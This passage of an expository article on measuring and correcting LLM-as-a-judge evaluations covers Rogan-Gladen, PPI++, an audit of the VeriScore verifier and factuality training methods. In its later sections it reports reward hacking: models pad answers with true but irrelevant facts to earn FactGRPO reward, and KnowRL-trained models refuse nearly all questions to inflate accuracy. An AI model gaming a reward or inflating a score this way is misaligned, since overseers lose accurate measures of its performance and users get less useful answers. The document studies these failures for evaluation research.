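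Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the alternative annotator test for projects in which different people label different items. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but it doesn't matter whose they are. The new test draws three labels per item and replaces one at random with the model's. It then measures agreement before and after the replacement, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with more than two labellers. If R_h is the agreement among the human labels and R_m the agreement after the replacement, the model passes when

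R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > 0

in at least 95% of repeated random draws of the items and labels. The last term lets disagreement rise by up to a tenth, so the model gets less leeway when people agree closely.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. In simulations, it accepted a judge that was better than the human annotators 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200, and accepted worse judges less than 5% of the time.

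One of the real datasets, a set of small photographs, also has known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate judges, but the annotators were right on 94% of the photographs, and passing is weaker evidence of accuracy when annotators are often wrong. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2.

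With a fixed budget, collecting three labels per item means checking fewer items. A budget of 384 labels could cover 384 claims once, which estimates 90% agreement to within 3 points. It could instead cover 128 claims three times, which estimates agreement to within about 5 points but also shows how often the annotators agree with each other. A developer can get some of the precision and still measure agreement between annotators by having three people label about 100 of the claims and one person label the rest.

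## Correcting a benchmark score with a human-checked sample

A developer who has paid people to check several hundred claims can also use the human labels to correct the judge's score. If the sample shows how often the judge labels false claims true and true claims false, the developer can use those error rates to estimate the share of claims that are true. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) recommends this correction and shows how to calculate its margin of error. That margin is often wider than the margin from averaging the human labels alone. Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels but needs new human labels for every model.

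### Working back from the judge's score

A judge labels a claim true either because it is true and the judge recognises it, or because it is false and the judge misses it. The expected share of claims labelled true is therefore

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = θ·(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J, the factor by which the judge's errors shrink differences in the true score, so dividing by it reverses that shrinkage.

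If 60% of a model's claims are true and the judge has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the judge correctly accepts 54% of all claims and wrongly accepts another 12%, so the model's raw score is 0.66. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60.

With 1,000 judged claims, the usual 95% interval around the raw score runs from 63% to 69% and excludes the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates and found that such intervals almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ. One exception is θ = 0.75, where misses and false alarms cancel out. The raw score is too high when θ is below 0.75 and too low when it is above.

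The same approach works with more than two labels, such as "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". It uses a table of how often the judge gives each label to each kind of claim instead of q0 and q1, and inverts that table as a matrix instead of dividing by J. Three labels require estimating six separate rates instead of two, so the human sample has to be larger.

### The margin of error

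In practice q0 and q1 are themselves estimates. If people label m1 true claims and m0 false ones, and the judge labels n others, the approximate variance of the corrected score is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

The first term comes from the judged claims and the other two from the human check. With n = 1,000 and 100 human labels for each kind of claim, the three terms are 0.00022, 0.00034 and 0.00032. Dividing their sum by J² = 0.36 nearly triples it. The 95% margin is ±9.7 points, and judging a million claims would reduce it only to ±8.4.

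Averaging 200 human labels from a random sample, without using the judge, gives a margin of error of 6.8 points. This average does not have the six-point bias that the correction removes from the judge's score.

How the developer divides the human labels also matters. The variance is smallest when

m0/m1 = [(1 − θ)/θ]·√[q0(1 − q0) / (q1(1 − q1))]

In this example, the rule gives 101 false claims and 99 true ones, so an equal split is almost ideal. If 95% of the model's claims were true, the best split would be 15 false and 185 true, because an error in the estimated miss rate would affect few claims. Lee and colleagues approximate this rule using the judge's raw score and a pilot sample of about ten claims of each kind.

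But finding 100 false claims in the example would take about 250 random checks. A random sample of 200 would contain about 120 true claims and 80 false ones, which gives a margin of 9.9 points.

### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference takes a simpler route. People label a random sample of the same model's claims, and the judge labels both that sample and a larger set. The developer measures how far the judge's score is from the human score on the sample, then applies the difference to the larger set:

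estimate = judge's score on the large set + (human score − judge's score on the sample)

In the example, we would expect the judge to label 132 of the 200 sampled claims true, while people label 120 true. The judge therefore overstates the share of true claims by six percentage points, and subtracting this from 0.66 gives 0.60. The developer does not need to estimate q0 or q1.

The variance is

Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − human)/n

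where N is now the number of claims that only the judge has labelled and n the number that people have labelled too. With N = 1,000 and n = 200, the margin is 6.5 points, slightly better than the human labels alone. With a poor judge it can be worse, because the judge's random errors add noise.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = human score + λ·(judge's score on the large set − judge's score on the sample)

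The judge now serves to detect whether the human sample was a lucky draw. Suppose people label 63% of the sample true, and the judge labels 69% of the sample true but only 66% of the large set. By the judge's measure, the sample was three points too favourable. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts all three, but part of that difference is chance variation in the judge's own errors, so the best adjustment is smaller. For true-or-false labels, the best weight is

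λ = θ(1 − θ)·J / [(1 + n/N)·p(1 − p)]

In the example, λ is 0.53 and the margin falls to 5.6 points, about what 295 human labels would give without the judge, though only 200 were collected. If the judge's labels carry no information, J and λ are both zero and the estimate is the human average. The developer must estimate λ from the data, but with a reasonably large sample the estimate is essentially never worse than the human average alone.

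The methods compare differently when the model is more factual. The second column gives the margins for the same judge with the true score raised to 0.95.

| Method (1,000 judged claims, 200 human labels) | Margin at θ = 0.60 | Margin at θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 labels per class | ±9.7 points | ±10.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±3.0 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 | ±4.9 |
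| PPI++ | ±5.6 | ±2.8 |

At 0.95, the Rogan-Gladen margin is over three times the margin from the human labels alone. A random sample would narrow it to about 8 points, still far wider than the human-only margin. PPI++ remains the best method, but the judge now adds very little.

### When Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone

Lee and colleagues also work out how good a judge must be for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat the human labels alone. Suppose the judge can label unlimited claims and people label a random sample of m. The first term of the variance disappears, m1 is about θ·m and m0 about (1 − θ)·m. If the judge is equally accurate on true and false claims, so that q0 = q1 = q, the variance becomes

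q(1 − q) / [m·(2q − 1)²]

The human average has variance θ(1 − θ)/m, so the correction wins when

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² < θ(1 − θ)

The right-hand side is never more than 1/4, which it reaches at θ = 0.5. Since q(1 − q) equals (1 − J²)/4, the correction can win only if J² is above 1/2. That requires

q > 1/2 + 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.854

A judge below 85.4% can't beat the human average at any base rate, and a judge just above that threshold beats it only when about half the claims are true.

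| Judge's accuracy on both kinds of claim | True scores at which Rogan-Gladen wins |
|---|---|
| 85.4% | 50% only |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

For a model whose claims are 95% true, the judge would have to be right on about 96% of true claims and about 96% of false claims. Few of the factuality judges described so far come close to that. The condition changes if q0 and q1 differ, but the judge in the worked example fails that version too.

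### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

PPI++ has no such threshold, but the savings it offers are also limited. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method using the same random samples can have a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. They also prove that a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

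1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. For true-or-false labels,

ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

In the worked example, ρ² is 0.385 and the limit is 1.63, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels could never give a more precise estimate than about 325 human labels alone. The same formula gives the previous section's rule that a judge with κ = 0.6 makes a human sample about one and a half times as useful. If the judge uses each label as often as the humans do, κ equals ρ, and 1/(1 − 0.36) is about 1.56.

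By their main theorem, ρ² can't exceed 1/2 when a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, so such a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. A factuality judge can easily meet this condition without anyone noticing, because if 95% of a model's claims are true, the limit applies to any judge that classifies no more than 95% of the claims correctly. Even a judge that caught all 50 false claims in 1,000 and wrongly flagged only 50 true ones would multiply the effective number of labels by just 1.9.

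This limit also settles when Rogan-Gladen is worth using on a single model. With unlimited judged claims and a random human sample, some algebra gives

variance of PPI++ = (1 − ρ²) × variance of human labels alone

variance of Rogan-Gladen = [(1 − ρ²)/ρ²] × variance of human labels alone

Rogan-Gladen therefore has lower variance than the average of the human labels only when ρ² is above 1/2, which the theorem rules out for a judge no more accurate than the model. Its variance is also higher than that of PPI++ unless the judge is perfect.

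Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. The savings in human labels were mostly below a factor of two. With right-or-wrong labels, they exceeded this limit only when strong judges assessed the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings somewhat, bringing them slightly above two for Llama-3-70B as well.

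The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum is four instead of two. A judge with a search engine or a reference answer may well have that advantage over a model answering from memory. But as models improve, the judge has to improve at least as fast to keep that advantage.

High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge will save human labels or rank models correctly. When few claims are false, a judge with J = 0 can agree with the truth on most of them, yet it would save no human labels. Dorner and colleagues also show that if a judge agrees with the truth on 90% of items for each of two models, its raw scores can rank them wrongly unless their true scores differ by more than 20 points. In the worst case, the ranking reverses completely. This can happen when a judge answers yes-or-no questions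 less accurately than every model it assesses, and the models get right everything the judge does. Each further question that a better model gets right is then one the judge got wrong, so the judge marks the model's correct answer as a mistake.

### A test on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested their correction on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins, with users' votes treated as the truth. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers for six older models. In each of 100 random splits, the researchers used 10% of the pairs to estimate the judge's error rates and the other 90% to test the correction.

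The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and some models were only about six points apart, so the correction often couldn't rank them correctly.

| Judge | Splits with fully correct ranking, raw score | Splits with fully correct ranking, corrected score |
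|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of pairs for calibration | 61% | 75% |

With GPT-4.1, the raw ranking was already good, and the correction mainly added noise until the researchers quadrupled the number of human labels. The worked example has the same problem near θ = 0.75. If the true score were 0.70, the raw score would be off by only two points, while the corrected score would have a standard error of nearly five. But a developer who knows only the raw score can't tell whether it is close to the true score.

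Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough for the correction to beat human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons. Votes also reflect taste, so some of the judges' "errors" on Chatbot Arena are disagreements with one user. A factuality judge checked against good reference labels could do better.

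### When the base rate shifts

Rogan-Gladen has been the weakest of the corrections so far, but it has an important advantage when developers reuse human labels from an older dataset, as they often do. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of true claims has changed, provided the judge's error rates have stayed the same, because q0 and q1 describe the judge's performance on true and false claims separately.

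Suppose the 200 human labels come from an older batch in which 80% of claims were true, while only 60% are true in the new batch. The judge's error rates are the same in both. On average, the methods would give:

| Method | Estimate for the new batch (truth: 0.60) |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 0.66 |
| Human labels alone | 0.80 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.68 |
| PPI++ | 0.74 |
| Conditional calibration | 0.73 |
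| Rogan-Gladen | 0.60 |

Conditional calibration measures what share of the judge's "true" and "false" labels are right in the old batch and applies those shares to the new one. As the first section explained, these shares depend on the base rate, so they don't carry over to the new batch. PPI++ does worse than the plain version because it relies more heavily on the old human labels. Using the old labels this way misuses the method, since Angelopoulos and colleagues require both sets of claims to come from the same population.

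Rogan-Gladen's advantage disappears if the new claims are also harder to judge. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the new batch, the raw score would be 0.63 and the corrected score 0.55. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also includes a version of its method with separate rates for different kinds of output. Both approaches divide the human labels among more groups, so each estimated rate is less certain.

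### One correction for several models

The judge's error rates can be measured once and used in the Rogan-Gladen correction for every new model, provided the rates are the same on every model's answers. Comparing ten models with 200 human labels each would take 2,000 labels, or $15,000 at the $7.50 per claim that JSFactCheckBench cost. A shared set of 200 labels would cost $1,500.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning and chose an answer. A judge then read the reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key.

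On biology questions, Mistral Large had J = 0.38 as a judge of Qwen's answers but only 0.09 as a judge of Gemma's. It wrongly rejected 1% of Qwen's correct answers and 25% of Gemma's, but missed similar shares of their wrong answers (61% and 65%). The definition of an error may explain part of the difference, because Mistral had to reject reasoning that did not lead directly to the answer, even if the answer was right. Whatever the cause, the rate of wrong rejections measured on Qwen's answers would have been a poor estimate of the rate on Gemma's.

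Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. These are the estimates of that difference with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
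| PPI++, same total number of labels as the shared correction | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared correction puts Gemma 33 points behind when it is really ahead, and its interval gives no hint of a problem. The raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the correction made the error much larger. When two models share the same error rates, the 1 − q0 terms cancel and the corrected difference is

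(p_A − p_B) / J

Dividing the raw difference by J does not change its sign as long as J is positive. With J = 0.38, the division makes the difference 2.6 times as large, including any part caused by the judge's error rates differing between the two models.

Fiedler gives the resulting bias for model A when the error rates come from model B:

bias = [θ_A·(q1_A − q1_B) − (1 − θ_A)·(q0_A − q0_B)] / J_B

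When most of a model's answers are right, a difference in sensitivity matters much more than an equal difference in specificity. With the biology figures, the formula puts Gemma's score about 46 points too low.

PPI++ avoids this problem only if each model has its own human labels. Fiedler shows that if human labels for one model's answers are used to correct another model's score, λ must equal 1/J to remove the bias, which makes the estimate identical to Rogan-Gladen's. With separate human labels for each model, λ shrinks as the judge gets worse. For Gemma's biology answers, λ would be below 0.1, so the useless judge would barely affect the estimate.

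Even so, PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead, and three of its four intervals across the study's two judges excluded the true difference. All four intervals came from the same random division of the questions into human-labelled and test sets, so one unlucky division could explain all three failures. Fiedler instead takes them as a sign that no estimator is safe when the judge is so poor, but PPI++ is unbiased however poor the judge is.

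On law questions, Mistral's raw scores were far too high, but the difference between them was almost right. Mistral put Gemma at 72% and Qwen at 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The two errors were nearly equal, so the raw difference was 2.5 points and the true difference was 2.6. A developer who checked only the difference would have concluded that Mistral was a good judge.

Fiedler recommends reporting q0, q1 and J for each model, along with the difference in J and its 95% interval. On biology, that interval ran from −0.46 to −0.13, which is clear evidence against sharing the correction. On maths, it ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. The check can therefore rule out a shared correction but can't show that one is safe. It also requires human labels for both models, which reduces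 the savings.

### From one factuality dataset to another

Multiple-choice exams are some way from factuality labelling, but Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found similar problems there. They tested judges on 14 datasets in which people had decided whether a document supported a claim. The claims came from summaries, answers to questions and other texts, mostly written by language models. These are the error rates for GPT-4-turbo, a judge from early 2024, on five of the datasets:

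| Dataset | False alarms | Misses | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal (model answers) | 7.5% | 16.1% | 0.76 |
| FactCheck-GPT (ChatGPT answers) | 25.6% | 14.5% | 0.60 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (dialogue summaries) | 3.7% | 59.3% | 0.37 |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 2.2% | 71.2% | 0.27 |
| ExpertQA (long answers) | 31.5% | 46.9% | 0.22 |

Correcting a score on one of these datasets with error rates from another could make it less accurate. About 80% of the claims in TofuEval-MediaSum are supported, and GPT-4-turbo's error rates there imply a raw score of about 89%. Correcting that score with the error rates from Reveal would raise it to about 96%, further from the true 80%. Newer judges probably make fewer errors, but a developer would still have to check that their error rates are stable across datasets.

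You can't predict even the direction of the error from J alone. On TofuEval-MediaSum, GPT-4-turbo and a small MiniCheck model had almost the same J, but GPT-4-turbo flagged 6% to 13% of each system's claims as unsupported, while the MiniCheck model flagged 30% to 36%. People found about 20% unsupported.

Godbole and Jia also tested whether a correction based on one system works for other systems doing the same task. They used RAGTruth, a collection of texts by six language models, with a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model as the judge. They estimated the judge's error rates on one system's claims, used those rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula for the other five, and repeated this for each system. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

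| RAGTruth subset | No correction | Rogan-Gladen | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Texts written from data (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction made the estimates worse on three of the four subsets. Calibrating on GPT-3.5-turbo gave the worst results, raising the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries to 65.6 points. This system made the fewest unsupported claims, so few that the estimate of the judge's miss rate was very poor. Small samples may explain much of the failure, but the judge's error rates probably also differed between systems. Across the 14 datasets, judges tended to miss errors in text copied almost word for word from the source and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily.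 A system that copies would therefore need a different correction from one that paraphrases.

The adjusted threshold worked better on all four subsets. It requires a judge that gives each claim a score, not only a label. The developer chooses the cut-off at which the judge's share of "unsupported" labels matches the human share on the calibration claims, so that misses and false alarms cancel. Choosing the cut-off that maximised the average of q0 and q1, and therefore J, made the estimates worse on every subset, so the best cut-off for labelling individual claims can be a poor one for estimating the overall score. Misses and false alarms cancel only near the base rate of the calibration claims, just as the raw score in the worked example was right only at θ = 0.75. If a new system makes far fewer unsupported claims than the calibration system, the developer needs to choose the cut-off again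 using human labels for the new system.

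## Five factuality training methods and an audit of their labels

Researchers can correct a benchmark score for label errors after the fact, but a model trained on those labels has already learned from the errors. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to rebuild five methods that train language models on automatic factuality labels. They trained the same model with each method and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. Label errors probably explain only part of this result. Reinforcement learning tolerates a surprising amount of random label error, but it goes wrong when a model can earn a better label without giving a better answer.

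### The five methods

FLAME and FactAlign score answers before training. FLAME teaches a model to prefer whichever of two answers has the larger share of supported claims. FactAlign marks whole answers and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable.

The other three use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and a program scores them. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer, with further points for format and supported reasoning. FAITH samples several answers to estimate whether the model knows a fact, adds that estimate to the prompt and bases part of the reward on it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the fifth method, FactGRPO, which was developed at Meta and rewards long answers for claims that search results support. The paper reports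 that, on six sets of questions, the share of supported claims rose by 23.1 percentage points on average and the number of supported claims rose by 23%.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method in its original setup, but could not fully reproduce any method's published results. One result they did reproduce shows that a higher score can be misleading. KnowRL's released model raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 2.0% to 5.7%, slightly more than its developers had reported. But that accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, and the refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%. Out of 500 questions, the released model answered two correctly, compared with nine for the original model.

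### Results on one base model

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers trained the same model with each one. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the trained models' short answers. VeriScore, the claim verifier from *VERISCORE*, scored their biographies and their answers to Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions.

| Training | SimpleQA correct | TruthfulQA correct | Biographies: supported claims / all claims | Biographies: precision | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
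|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 41.6% | 12.0 / 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 10.6 / 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 11.7 / 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 11.3 / 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 10.1 / 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.4 / 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

Precision here is the share of supported claims in each answer, averaged over answers, so short and long answers count equally. This is why the untrained model's precision is 35% even though 43% of all its biography claims (12.0 of 27.6) are supported.

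FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because its biographies average only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. Only two improvements were statistically significant, and both appeared after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. FAITH improved in precision, and FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

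These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they look. The researchers trained each method once, on a fairly small model, and updated only a small set of added weights. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number. FLAME is meant to learn from the model's own text, but here it learned from text by Llama-2-70B and by people. That difference probably matters, as the experiment with self-filtered training data suggested. The published gains may well return with full training. The study does show that they don't appear with such limited training, and that several of the scores used to report them can rise for reasons other than better factuality.

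### Two people check VeriScore

VeriScore could also have missed real gains. It extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and can be checked against a source, and in this study it compared each claim with ten search results. Two of the paper's authors audited 300 of its verdicts, 50 from each of the six models and at most one per answer. The sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and was also balanced between claims that another automatic check had called relevant and irrelevant.

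The annotators worked independently and didn't see the automatic labels. They saw the claim, the sentences around it and the search results, and had to ignore anything they already knew about the subject. A claim counted as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled (κ = 0.50). VeriScore agreed with each of them about as often, matching the first on 80% of claims and the second on 75%. It matched their consensus on 84% (κ = 0.65), but that doesn't show it is more reliable than the annotators, because the consensus covers only the 203 claims on which they agreed and leaves out the harder claims that divided them.

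Within the consensus, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Those percentages, together with the overall agreement, imply roughly these counts:

| | VeriScore: supported | VeriScore: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: supported | 118 | 28 |
| Annotators: unsupported | 4 | 53 |

Most of the errors are false alarms, as Zhao and colleagues also found for SAFE. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, an underestimate.

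Extraction caused other problems that this table doesn't show. VeriScore turned a list of singles by the musician Mindy Smith into "claims" consisting only of song titles, and labelled them supported. It also counted near-duplicate claims separately, so one answer earned credit several times for saying that a woman was a community leader. The two annotators agreed that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

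### Reweighting a balanced audit

It is tempting to read VeriScore's sensitivity straight off the table, as 118 / 146 = 81%. But this is another balanced sample, so we first have to weight each verdict by how often VeriScore gives it in the data. If a is the share of claims it accepts, then

share really supported = 0.97·a + 0.35·(1 − a)

The 0.35 is the share of rejected claims that the annotators found supported. For the untrained model's biographies, a is 12.0 / 27.6, or 43%, so

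0.97 × 0.43 + 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.62

About 62% of the claims would be supported, compared with the 43% that VeriScore accepts. The same weights give the other rates:

| | Balanced audit | Reweighted to the biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Claims really supported | 72% | 62% |
| Sensitivity (q1) | 81% | 68% |
| Specificity (q0) | 93% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 79% |
| Youden's J | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The 62% illustrates the method and is not a reliable estimate of the model's factual accuracy. It applies rates pooled over six models and two kinds of prompt to one model's biographies, even though the share of correct verdicts changes with the base rate. The audit also oversampled irrelevant claims, which made up about half of the sample but only about 12% of the supported claims in the untrained model's biographies. A proper reweighting would weight the audited rate for each of the four groups by that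 group's share of the data.

The 35% is also uncertain because it comes from about 81 rejected claims. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 25% to 45%, which alone would move the 62% to anywhere between 56% and 68%. The annotators agreed on these 81 claims out of about 150 that were rejected. The 35% would be 19% if they had settled all the others as unsupported, and 65% if they had settled them all as supported.

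Errors on this scale could easily have made a small real gain indistinguishable from noise. With J = 0.65 for every model, a true gain of 10 points would be measured as 6.5. A gain of 20 points would still have been visible, unless the training had also made VeriScore stricter.

### Changing the evidence and the judge

VeriScore checks claims against web search results. Amatya and colleagues used the same verifier to check the same biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead. For the untrained model, supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5 per biography and precision fell from 35% to 14%. The verdicts matched on 73% of its claims. Almost every claim that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, so the disagreement came mostly from true details that an encyclopedia leaves out, a problem that FActScore's freelancers also had.

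The models' scores fell by different amounts, so their ranking changed too. With web search, FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model. With Wikipedia, both scored above it, FactGRPO significantly so. A developer who had tested FactGRPO only against Wikipedia could have reported in good faith that it worked. The verdicts based on Wikipedia were no better as labels. When annotators checked them against the Wikipedia passages, they confirmed 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections.

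The choice of judge for short answers affected the conclusions less. When the open model gpt-oss-120b regraded TruthfulQA, up to a third of the labels changed, and the untrained model's score rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. FLAME narrowly overtook FactAlign for first place, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did far worse than the rest. Claim extraction also varied between runs, and two scoring runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

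### Why training can survive wrong labels

The reinforcement learning methods most relevant here have the model write several answers to the same prompt, then reward each answer by how far its score is above or below the group's average, so only differences between the answers' scores affect training. GRPO, the best known of these methods, also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

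Suppose a judge rewards each claim with 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and its error rates are the same for all claims. Let r be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A true claim earns q1 on average and a false one earns 1 − q0, or in one formula

expected reward = J·r + (1 − q0)

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this formula to explain why training still works despite random errors. Every answer's score includes the constant 1 − q0, so subtracting the group's average removes it and leaves the true difference multiplied by J. With VeriScore's reweighted rates, an answer with 80% true claims would score 0.55 on average and one with 60% would score 0.42. The better answer still scores higher, but by 13 points instead of 20. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training favors answers with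 a smaller share of true claims.

All of this depends on the error rates being the same for every answer the model might give. Take an invented judge that accepts 90% of true claims about famous people, 50% of true claims about obscure ones, and 3% of false claims about either. An answer full of obscure details, 90% of them true, would score 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.45. An answer made of famous details, only 60% of them true, would score 0.55. The judge has J = 0.87 on one kind of claim and 0.47 on the other, both respectable, yet it prefers the less accurate answer. In general, the better answer A beats the worse answer B only if

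J_A·s_A + (1 − q0_A) > J_B·s_B + (1 − q0_B)

where s is the share of an answer's claims that are true. A verifier that rejects whatever a search can't confirm is likely to have something like this bias, and a model trained on it would learn to stick to well-documented subjects.

Refusals are a special case because a judge can recognise them almost perfectly. In KnowRL's scheme, a model with a probability p of being right expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points for answering and 1 point for refusing. With perfect labels, as Amatya and colleagues point out, it should therefore refuse whenever p is below two thirds. A judge that rejects correct answers strengthens this incentive. If it rejected 30% of them and accepted no wrong ones, answering would score better only when 0.7·p exceeded two thirds, which requires p above 95%. Four of the researchers' KnowRL runs ended up refusing 97% to 100% of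 the time. The incentive can't be the whole explanation, since another run with the same reward kept refusals near 0.2% after a preparatory round of fine-tuning and with a lower learning rate.

### Paying for true but irrelevant claims

A reward can go wrong even when every label is right. With S supported claims out of T, FactGRPO's reward for a well-formed answer is

S / (T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

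Chen and colleagues added the second term because a model rewarded only for precision learned to write very little. Rewarding detail as well created another loophole. Early in their work, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and said it had few details. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law, which VeriScore would correctly accept.

The third term is meant to close the loophole, but its weight μ is only 0.1 in the released settings (and λ is zero). In an example from Amatya and colleagues, a model asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, said it didn't know him and explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. That answer scored 0.93 on the first term. A biography with the untrained model's average of 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6 would get 0.42, or 0.52 if the judge preferred it. A model that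 maximised this reward would therefore give general facts about garden design instead of a biography.

There is little sign that 400 steps of training made the model add more filler. The paper describes the filler as reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its reward without doing the task better. It reports that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such filler and that the reward rose with the amount. But 36% was the lowest figure among the methods that write long answers, and the highest was 46%. FactGRPO's biographies also contained about 1.1 irrelevant supported claims each, compared with about 1.4 for the untrained model. The relevance labels were too strict as well, since the annotators confirmed only 55% of the claims marked irrelevant. The paper does show convincingly that adding filler raises the reward, but better evidence that a model will learn to exploit this comes from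 Leon Wildes.

### What random errors cost

Other researchers have trained models with deliberately faulty rewards, mostly on mathematics and programming, where they can check whether an answer is right. Papers in this area call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive", but here it is called a miss.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and flipped some of the rewards at random. Before training, it solved 12.8% of the test problems at the first attempt. These are the averages over five runs:

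| False alarms | Misses | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

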